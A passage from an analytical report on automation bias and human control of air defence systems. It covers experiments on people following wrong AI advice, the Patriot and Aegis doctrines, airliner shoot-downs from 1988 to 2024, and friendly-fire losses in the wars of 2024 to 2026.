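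In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for skill and background.

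The difference may be wider still, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Cadets had been right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and civilians in 52 per cent. If those rates held in the test and half of the advice was wrong, the wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer this often:

- **Cadets:** 516 trials × 0.5 × 0.77 = about 199 times, and they gave way in 20 of them, or 10 per cent.
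- **Civilians:** 1,592 trials × 0.5 × 0.52 = about 414 times, and they gave way in 143 of them, or 35 per cent.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it described the adviser as still under test (4.6 per cent). The civilians' rates were almost the same in both cases.

Cadets seemed no better than civilians at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer, leaving nothing to change. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 1,580 trials, close to the study's count of 1,592.

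Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' caution, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also volunteered, had more technical education and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a related explanation. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Where experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

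A Patriot crew has expertise and a great deal at stake, so both findings suggest that it might do better than the public. Other features of the job suggest that it might do worse. The cadets chose an answer before they saw the advice, while a Patriot operator sees the computer's label first. The cadets' adviser was wrong about half the time, and the survey took about 12 minutes. People who spend hours watching a system that is nearly always right get much less practice in doubting it, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more errors with aids that were consistently accurate. The study also tested only errors of commission, so it does not cover an operator in automatic mode who fails to notice that a veto is needed.

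The experiments make it credible that automation bias is a general tendency, and the West Point results suggest that it varies a good deal between groups. But they can't show how strong the bias was in a control van in 2003. A closer test would give trained operators one wrong label hidden among many correct ones at the end of a long watch.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

A CSET brief by Kahn and colleagues compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has similar automatic functions, and argues that the two services developed opposite habits in using them. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled its crews to trust it. The Navy had several qualified officers and sailors work on identifying a track even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

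Although the Navy taught its sailors to doubt the equipment, the same manual required the crew to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came. A Patriot crew made that inference about the Tornado.

According to the brief, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents and a person confirmed the shot, but it does not specify which incidents. The Tornado shootdown is more likely to be one of them than the F/A-18 shootdown, because every detailed account of the F/A-18 except Central Command's describes an automatic launch. If the crew did approve the shot at the Tornado, their approval added little protection, which supports Bode and Watts's argument that the semi-automatic and automatic modes differ less in use than on paper.

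The comparison is a poor test of organisation because Patriot and Aegis differed in too many other ways. Two soldiers in a van ran a Patriot engagement, while an Aegis watch had ten or twelve people and the captain close by. Aegis officers could write detailed conditions for automatic fire, but Patriot crews had only a handful of modes. In Iraq, Patriot faced ballistic missiles over land, with friendly jets overhead and poor links to other radars. The brief also excludes time pressure, workload and stress from its scope, although it attributes the *Vincennes* shoot-down to extreme stress. Any of these factors could explain some of the difference in results.

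The results do not clearly favour the Navy. Patriot killed three airmen in two mistaken engagements, while one mistake by an Aegis ship killed nearly 300 people, after the crew misread or disregarded correct information from the system. Nobody can say which service's habits were safer, because there were so few accidents and there is no count of how often each system tracked friendly or civilian aircraft. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry a risk of accidents.

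A better comparison would be between two forces using the same Patriot software under different rules. The closest case in this record is the US Army before and after 1991, when the guidance changed but the system stayed much the same. However, the main target changed from aircraft to ballistic missiles at the same time, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the guidance.

The comparison does show that automatic mode alone does not determine how much people supervise it. The Navy had the same option as the Army but assigned more people and added more checks.

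### What the Army changed

The laboratory's two main recommendations, made in October 2004, were to give operators real control over engagements and to develop more expert crews. The Army did more about the first than the second.

Its clearest technical change was a setting called Weapon Safe. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article by Hawley, describes it as a replacement for the improvised practice of putting launchers on standby. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. An order to bring launchers to ready would no longer fire a missile by accident, as most accounts say happened in the F/A-18 shoot-down. But Weapon Safe cannot make the operator examine the track before consenting, so it would have given the Tornado less protection if the Patriot crew did approve the shot. Operators also have to turn it off in a saturation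 attack.

The Army also tried to move the firing decision out of the van. Hawley quotes the view that having "two people" run an engagement there was "no longer viable". The Army tested a fire coordination centre at the battalion's command post, modelled on the room from which an Aegis crew fights its ship. The larger team would have a fuller picture of the air battle, but it was unclear whether it could use that picture quickly enough against a ballistic missile.

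That 2006 test also covered new software meant to correct many of the faults from Iraq. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the training standard provided. But the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems, according to Hawley. A few years later, after another Patriot test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing said much the same about training.

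To build expertise, the Army bought training equipment more readily than it changed how it trained and managed its crews. The laboratory and the air defence school ran a successful demonstration course with expert instructors and deliberate practice, and units could then acquire the stand-alone trainers used in the course. But by 2011 there had been little follow-up on deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important part of the reform. Personnel rules still made it hard to keep a crew together long enough to become expert.

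Hawley's 2017 paper reports some improvement. The Army had accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley thought was perhaps the most important change. It had also added oversight to the chain of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators how to query the system about a doubtful label. But training was not substantially longer, and crews still did not stay in the job long enough to master it. The errors of 2003 still appeared in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for.

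## Airliners shot down by human decision, 1988 to 2024

A person who must approve each shot can still misidentify the target. Four airliner shoot-downs between 1988 and 2024 killed 802 people, and in at least three of them someone decided to launch. In the Patriot cases, by contrast, the computer misidentified the target and, in one case, probably fired by itself.

### What Aegis recorded about Iran Air 655

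On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that fighters and airliners shared. The flight, an Airbus on a scheduled service to Dubai, left 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after take-off the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself, and another crew member pressed the button that authorised the launch.

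The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), written by a team led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Aegis had recorded the track second by second, so the team could compare the crew's memories with the data on their consoles. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Distance from the ship | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
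|---|---|---|
| 34 miles | 6,160 feet, 334 knots | A military IFF code, and so an F-14 fighter |
| 20 miles | 10,000 feet, 360 knots | 10,000 feet, in a radio warning |
| 16 miles | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | About 11,000 feet |
| 12 miles | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Height falling |
| 10 miles (launch) | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |
| 8 miles (impact) | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | About 7,000 feet |

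The airliner climbed steadily throughout its flight and stayed inside its air corridor. Rogers's crew had its altitude roughly right until it was about 15 miles away, less than a minute before he decided to fire.

### How the airliner became an F-14

Aegis received only one IFF code from the airliner, 6760 in Mode III. Civil and military aircraft can both reply in Mode III, but Mode II is for military aircraft. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II code 1100. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification announced that the aircraft was replying with code 1100.

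He was reading a separate IFF display. Its operator had to set by hand the distance at which the equipment listened for replies, and the setting did not follow the aircraft. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and then kept the same setting for almost 90 seconds. At about 300 knots, the airliner would have moved

300 × 90 ÷ 3,600 = 7.5 nautical miles

in that time, while the equipment was still listening near the airport. Fogarty's team concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far over the sea, which would explain how it reached the ship.

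The main computer never attached the military code to the track. The tactical information coordinator, a sailor who helped maintain the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. But several people had already heard "F-14" on the internal voice circuits, and another operator added that label to the track on the large screens in front of the captain.

The tactical information coordinator then reported that the aircraft was descending. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking fighter might well dive. He also thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak, so he used every gap on the circuit to repeat his warnings, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

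Fogarty's team also considered a simpler mistake, that he had confused distance with height. This fits well with the figures he remembered, which were 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and 10,000 feet at 10 miles. From 11 miles inwards, anyone who read the distance as thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile, the rate he reported. Both explanations could be true, since someone expecting a dive would be less likely to question a falling number.

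Neither explanation accounts for every wrong figure. One operator remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet and 6 miles away. The recordings show that it was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Some of the crew's evidence about a dive may therefore come from watching the airliner fall after they had hit it.

### Expectation and time pressure

Rogers and his crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. In the month before the shoot-down, US ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew with that experience would naturally suspect that an aircraft that ignored its warnings was military.

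The airliner's silence was weak evidence, however. An airliner could not hear the warnings on the military distress frequency, and the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the civil one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The flight had left late, so it did not match the timetable, and Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide.

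Rogers first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers had selected the gunboats on his own display and relied on his air warfare officer for information about the aircraft. The large screens could not show the aircraft's altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller console display.

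An officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. As it came closer, the air warfare officer passed on reports that it was diving without looking at the display directly in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people making the reports.

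On the nearby frigate *Sides*, which did not have Aegis, some of the watch saw the aircraft's Mode III code, noticed that it was climbing, and concluded it was an Iranian airliner. The frigate's captain also judged it no threat to his ship. It was easier for him to stay calm, because *Sides* was not fighting the gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. But his crew's assessment shows that people could interpret the evidence correctly in the time available.

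The task force commander had agreed to the engagement, provided that *Vincennes* warned the aircraft first. He had no live data link for checking the ship's report, so his approval gave the passengers little extra protection.

### Whether the correct height would have saved the airliner

Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on information from the ship's computer. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure to the air warfare officer for failing to check it.

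Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He argued that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack the ship, and that a fighter might use a civil code as a disguise. Even without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept treating the track as "unidentified assumed hostile", the status it received when it left the coast. Crowe thought the crew's errors had not decided the outcome, and the defence secretary accepted his advice to withdraw the censure.

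Crowe himself had told the public that the aircraft was diving, that it was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and that it was outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three. Crowe was therefore not a detached judge of how much the errors mattered, though this doesn't make his later argument wrong.

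Crist and Fogarty make the better argument about the altitude. Rogers had already held his fire once because he lacked a piece of evidence, so he was not determined to shoot regardless of what he was told. If someone had told him that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet, he would have had another reason to doubt that it was attacking. He might still have fired, since the aircraft kept coming and he had only seconds left.

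Paying attention to Aegis would not have settled what the aircraft was. The system supplied the height, speed, course and IFF code, and people had to work out whether these belonged to an airliner or a fighter. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never claimed that Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

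### Ukraine International 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Expecting retaliation, it put its air defences on their highest alert but kept Tehran's airspace open. At 6.12 a.m. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from the city's main airport. Within three minutes, a crew from the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had fired at it with a Tor-M1, a vehicle-mounted short-range missile system. All 176 people aboard died.

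The Iranian explanation begins with a move of about 100 metres. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, the crew moved the vehicle on the day of the shoot-down, and the operator's idea of direction was then wrong by 105 degrees. If the airport's true bearing was 130 degrees, roughly south-east, his screen would have shown departing aircraft at

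130 + 105 = 235 degrees,

roughly south-west. A jet climbing out of Tehran would have seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq, where the crew expected an American attack to begin.

*The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a Government of Canada team with access to classified intelligence, gives Iran's timings for the shootdown. The operator classified the track as a threat at 6:13:56. He tried to reach his coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. After another 20 seconds he fired a missile without permission, and he fired a second 30 seconds later.

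The operator therefore had 43 seconds between classifying the track and launching. Shortly after the shoot-down, a Guards commander had said that the operator had ten seconds to decide and mistook the jet for a cruise missile. Either way, Iranian procedure required him to contact the centre to check the target and get approval, but the launcher could fire without that approval. When the link failed, he took the lack of an answer as a reason to decide alone.

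The wrong direction alone should not have misled the operator. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment would not have changed the jet's apparent speed or climb. Iran's civil aviation authority also accepted that he could still have recognised an airliner, according to Dawn's *Human errors led to Ukrainian airliner’s downing, says Iran report*. The airliner's transponder was working, but the Canadian team could not establish whether the launcher had IFF equipment or, if it did, whether that equipment could read a civil reply. Russian sets may use a different frequency band from civil transponders. The main screen on such systems typically shows an unidentified object as a simple icon, so the operator would have had to look for its height and climb.

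The Canadian team agreed that the operator probably mistook the jet for a hostile target, and found no evidence of a planned attack on the airliner. It disputed Iran's emphasis on one man's errors. Senior officials had placed missile launchers near a busy airport without closing the airspace or warning airlines, and the operator's commanders should have noticed a direction error as large as 105 degrees.

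How badly the commanders failed depends partly on when the crew switched the launcher on. Iran said the crew moved the launcher at 4.54 a.m. and left it on standby until 6.07. If so, Flight 752 was the first departure that could have appeared to the operator to come from the wrong direction. The Canadian team thought such a long standby implausible during a high alert. If the launcher was active from 4.54, the four airliners that took off between then and Flight 752's departure would probably have appeared in the wrong place too. The operator or his commanders must then have dealt with them without firing, and missed four chances to find the fault.

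The Canadian view is more plausible, given the alert, but it is an inference. Iran controlled the witnesses and the launcher's recordings and made neither available. Canada was also a party to the dispute, because it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking compensation from Iran. Its report is more persuasive about the open airspace, which anyone could check from flight records, than about the conversations between the operator and his commanders, which nobody outside Iran has heard.

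The link may have failed because it was overloaded. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming, and pointed out that a general failure should have affected other launchers too. The network is most likely to be heavily loaded during an alert, when operators most need to ask someone else what they are looking at.

### Malaysia Airlines 17 and Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 17 July 2014 a missile from a Buk, a Soviet-designed air defence system, destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. A Dutch court found in 2022 that the launcher had come from Russia and had fired the missile from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. The court convicted three men of murder, in their absence, for their part in deploying the launcher. In 2025 the council of the UN's civil aviation agency and the European Court of Human Rights each held Russia responsible.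 Russia denies involvement.

The Dutch court thought the crew had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft. The crew launched the missile deliberately, but investigators could not establish who they were or exactly what orders they had. It is also not known what the radar display showed. A complete Buk battery has a separate search radar and a command vehicle, and a launcher working alone gives its crew a much narrower view of the sky. This could help explain the mistake, but nobody can say how much without the crew's account or recordings.

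On 25 December 2024, Russian air defence fire damaged Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 as it flew from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia. The pilots got the aircraft across the Caspian Sea before it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (Вести.UZ, 2026) reports that 38 of the 67 people aboard died, and attributes the crash to an accidental firing of the air defence system. *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* (Петрова, 2026) reports that Russia and Azerbaijan issued a joint statement settling the matter in April 2026.

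This case is the least certain example of a human decision, because an accidental firing could mean either a mistaken decision or a technical fault. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He mentioned a Ukrainian drone in the area and technical failures in the air defence system. If the crew was firing at a drone, the airliner may have been hit during an attack on a legitimate target. If the crew took the airliner for a drone, this was another misidentification. What the operator did and what the radar showed are not publicly known.

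### Human approval and the machine's data

| Flight | Deaths | Operator's role | What the machine showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 290 | The captain fired after his crew reported a diving F-14 | A climbing aircraft with a civil code, and one stray military reply on a separate display |
| Malaysia Airlines 17 | 298 | A crew fired, probably at what it took for a military aircraft | Not publicly known |
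| Ukraine International 752 | 176 | By Iran's account, the operator fired twice without permission | An aircraft coming from the wrong direction, probably with its speed and climb correct |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | 38 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

The first three cases show that a human decision does not by itself prevent misidentification. Bode and Watts conclude more broadly that human control over such systems has become meaningless in some situations, but the airliner cases support only the narrower conclusion. Rogers had several minutes, a large crew, and correct information available a few feet away. His control failed because he received wrong information and nobody checked it.

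The crew of *Vincennes* believed one another over the data on their consoles, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. In 1988 Aegis had measured the height correctly and a person had attached the wrong label. In 2003 Patriot's computer attached the wrong label, at least to the Tornado, and the crew trusted it. A better rule for both cases than "trust the machine" is to compare the label with the underlying measurements, though these can also mislead if the crew has set up the equipment wrongly, as happened in Tehran.

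None of this shows that an automatic mode would have been safer. At launch, the Iranian airliner was flying at about 3,950 metres and roughly 198 metres per second. An Aegis doctrine statement that allowed automatic fire only at tracks below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second would have excluded it, while one that covered any approaching, non-friendly track within ten miles would have led to its destruction. The result would have depended on which statement the officers had written. In Tehran, an automatic launcher with the same misalignment might have fired sooner, without the failed call to the coordination centre.

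Counting deaths doesn't help either, because an airliner carries far more people than a fighter and the count leaves out the aircraft that people and automatic systems correctly left alone. Air traffic controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week of July 1988, or about 7,600 in 30 days at that rate. Not all of them came near a US warship, but crews in the region evidently let a great many airliners pass. No comparable count exists for automatic modes.

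Commanders also assign different work to people and automatic modes. An Aegis captain, for example, may reserve Auto-Special for missiles, which leaves the crew to decide about nearly all the aircraft. The crew would then shoot down more airliners by mistake than the automatic mode would, even if both were equally good at telling an airliner from a threat.

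## Mistaken shoot-downs in the wars of 2024 to 2026

In the two decades after the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, NATO made the encrypted Mode 5 its standard form of IFF, and the US Army gave Patriot operators more control and added the accidents to their training. US and allied forces still fired at their own side's aircraft in at least four incidents between February 2024 and December 2026, and five American fighters went down. All nine crew members ejected and survived.

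Most of these incidents are weak evidence about automated air defence. An Aegis cruiser shot down one of the five fighters, and the Navy investigated that case at length. Other aircraft, rather than ships or ground batteries, probably shot down the remaining four.

### *Gettysburg* and the returning jets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was running air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen, were attacking ships. On 21 December the carrier's jets struck Yemen for the first time. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than *Gettysburg*'s crew had expected.

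At about 11.25 p.m. GMT, early the next morning in the Red Sea, *Gettysburg* fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F that was coming back to land, and then another at a second F/A-18F. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the first crew thought the ship was shooting at a drone until the missile turned towards them, and that they ejected just before it hit. The second pilot lit the afterburners and watched the other missile's motor burn out. That missile passed about 100 feet from the jet and fell into the sea. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

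The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The screens showed the jets only as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). On this account, people misidentified the aircraft, as they did on *Vincennes*, whereas in 2003 Patriot's computer did so. A jet slowing down to land usually flies much more slowly than a cruise missile, so checking the tracks' speed might have exposed the mistake, but the Navy's public summary does not give the jets' speed.

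Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe problems with every source of evidence that should have identified the jets as friendly.

| Evidence | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | The ship's equipment failed repeatedly, and sometimes did not display Mode 5 replies |
| Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions | It had worked poorly for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening |
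| The ship's own radar | The crew reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it shortly before the shots |
| The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead | Its radar had a fault |
| The flight plan | The ship took no part in planning the strike, and its crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed |

The watch changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new team did not know IFF was faulty, so the lack of a friendly reply looked like evidence of an enemy.

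The most harmful error was probably the belief that every friendly aircraft was back on deck. If that had been true, anything still in the air would have belonged to the enemy, but two crews were still on their way back.

### Faults in the ship's computer

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more technical explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. He also openly sympathises with captains, whom he thinks the Navy sacrifices to avoid awkward questions.

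Eyer writes that Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and blocks the launch if it gets a valid reply. In his account, at least one operator got a valid reply from the jet. Then the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked the jet up again, someone identified it as a "Vampire", an incoming hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer.

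Eyer says the fault was in Command and Decision, the central computer program that also runs an Aegis ship's doctrine statements. It was delaying IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports, and nobody had warned the crew.

If he is right, the crew had much less protection than it seemed to have, because a problem in one central computer could stop all three kinds of message, so they were not independent checks. The two Patriot batteries in 2003 had a similar weakness, since they could share an error.

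The investigation supports part of this account. TWZ quotes investigators describing Mode 5 replies that were not displayed and a fault in the Link 16 position reports, and a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. The claims that the reply was valid and that the report was stuck come from Eyer's sources.

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the causes as too little training together, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means sailors speaking up, and insisting, when they think a superior is wrong. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF malfunction, or with the more than $55 million the Navy has since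 spent correcting faults in Aegis.

The investigators listed the broken IFF and data links among the circumstances, but they thought the captain could have understood those faults and allowed for them. A captain who knows that IFF is unreliable should treat a missing reply as almost no evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* adds that investigators criticised the crew for trusting the accuracy of the ship's technology too much. This is an omission error caused by automation bias, because the crew expected the equipment to mark any friendly aircraft and took the missing mark to mean that the jets were not friendly. As far as the public findings show, no computer identified the jets as missiles.

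### Training and fatigue

*Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group it was defending. The group had planned a ten-day exercise before deploying but cut it to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. One official told investigators that the staff finished one item and moved to the next, without the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The Army's board of inquiry had criticised Patriot training for much the same habit.

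There is less evidence that fatigue contributed. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, says tiredness may have played a role. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand events. Neither reports how long anyone had worked or slept. The change of watch is a better-supported cause. The incoming team may be less tired, but they know only what the outgoing team tells them, and here they were not told the state of IFF.

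### Who gave the order, and who could have stopped it

The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", although it accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation. He left the ship about a month after the shoot-down. Air Force Times says that the Navy relieved him of command, while Eyer says that he handed over command in the ordinary way.

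The level of automation is not publicly known. It seems unlikely that the captain's "decision" was to switch on Auto-Special, the only one of the four Aegis settings that launches without human action. Investigators wrote of "decisions to shoot", in the plural, and the ship targeted a third jet without firing. Both details fit a person deciding each shot better than a system that fires until someone stops it. *Gettysburg* is best counted as a human decision with the mode unknown.

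The admiral commanding the strike group could have vetoed the shots, and the carrier had better information than the cruiser. At 11.25 the group's military lawyer noticed that friendly tracks matched that of a supposed cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Eyer adds that someone aboard the carrier had already announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard over the noise.

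The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, and that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". That second finding is fair for the evening as a whole but harsh for the second jet alone, because both missiles left the ship between 11.25 and 11.26, so anyone reacting to the first launch had less than two minutes before the second.

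### Whether the reforms had worked

After 2003 the Army tested a Patriot command post modelled on the Aegis combat room. The team in *Gettysburg*'s Aegis combat room was larger than a Patriot crew, but it did not correct the captain. A larger crew helps only if someone in it has the right information and states it forcefully.

The faults also resemble those the Defense Science Board listed after 2003, especially unreliable IFF and poor sharing of tracks between units. The newer encryption did not help, because the weak point in 2024 was how the ship handled IFF replies after receiving them.

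A rough count gives a lower rate of fire at friendly aircraft than in 2003, but it is weak evidence of improvement. By the night of the shoot-down, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times. If each attempt had led to one engagement, the two shots at friendly jets would be about 1 per cent of the total, compared with 18 per cent for US Patriot units in 2003. But some attacks involved several weapons and others drew no fire. There were also far more real attacks than in 2003, which would lower the percentage even if identification had not improved.

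After the accident, the Navy corrected software and started 15 training initiatives. Officials who described these measures mentioned no tighter limit on when a ship may fire. In 2003, by contrast, commanders restricted Patriot after each shoot-down. The Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, so it may have changed the rules without announcing it.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

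Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait soon after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, while flying in the American campaign against Iran, which had begun two days earlier. All six airmen ejected and survived. US Central Command said that day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait accepted responsibility and both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior*.

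Early rumours pointed to a battery on the ground, perhaps a Patriot, as the phrase "air defenses" also suggests. Two days later, according to TWZ, a Wall Street Journal reporter wrote that three people familiar with the first reports of the incident had told her a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and brought down all three jets.

Video from the ground supports the second version. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes footage of an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E in a clear sky. The F-15E looked as if a small missile had hit it from behind, probably a heat-seeking Sidewinder. Nobody had confirmed that the video was authentic, though Newdick thought all the evidence suggested it was.

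The two versions may not conflict, because fighters are part of a country's air defences and Central Command's wording could cover a Kuwaiti F/A-18. But official sources have not reconciled them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which includes reports from September 2026, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without naming a weapon. In December the Associated Press was still attributing the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

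If the F/A-18 account is right, a person fired the missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that the pilot selects the missile, the radar locks on to a target almost at once, and the aircraft points the missile's seeker at the target and displays a cue to shoot. The missile launches only when the pilot presses the trigger. In this report's terms, that is close to semi-automatic fire, with the pilot near enough to see the target. If a ground battery fired instead, its mode is unknown.

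The reason for the mistake is also unknown. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He thought a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and the pilot then saw what he expected to see, but he found even this barely plausible. The threat from Iranian aircraft was real, since a Qatari fighter shot down two the same week.

If the jets were flying together and the pilot had decided that the first was Iranian, he would probably have assumed the same of the others, a shortcut that the Joint Chiefs of Staff call formation assessment. All three shots would then follow from a single mistake. Newdick considered it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, which is true if the pilot judged each jet separately.

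Visual identification has failed before. In 1994 the pilots of two US F-15s misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by eye over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

### The *Hessen* and the Reaper

The German frigate *Hessen* made a similar mistake in February 2024, when it fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large uncrewed surveillance and attack aircraft, over the Red Sea. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. The ship's operating mode is not publicly known.

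If the crew believed it was shooting at a hostile drone, it correctly classified the target as a drone and only misidentified whose it was. A rule that machines may fire at machines would have allowed the shot, and the error would have destroyed an expensive aircraft. The *Hessen* case illustrates why supporters want the rule, since even a bad mistake about whose side a drone is on kills nobody in the air.

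The Reaper incident is less reassuring about the crew's ability to tell friend from enemy. The Reaper survived because a second fault happened to cancel the first. Classification protected people here only because the object really was a drone. *Gettysburg*'s crew also believed it was firing at uncrewed objects.

### An F-16 and a new name for friendly fire

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down off the coast of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and US forces in the area. The pilot ejected. Two days later Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

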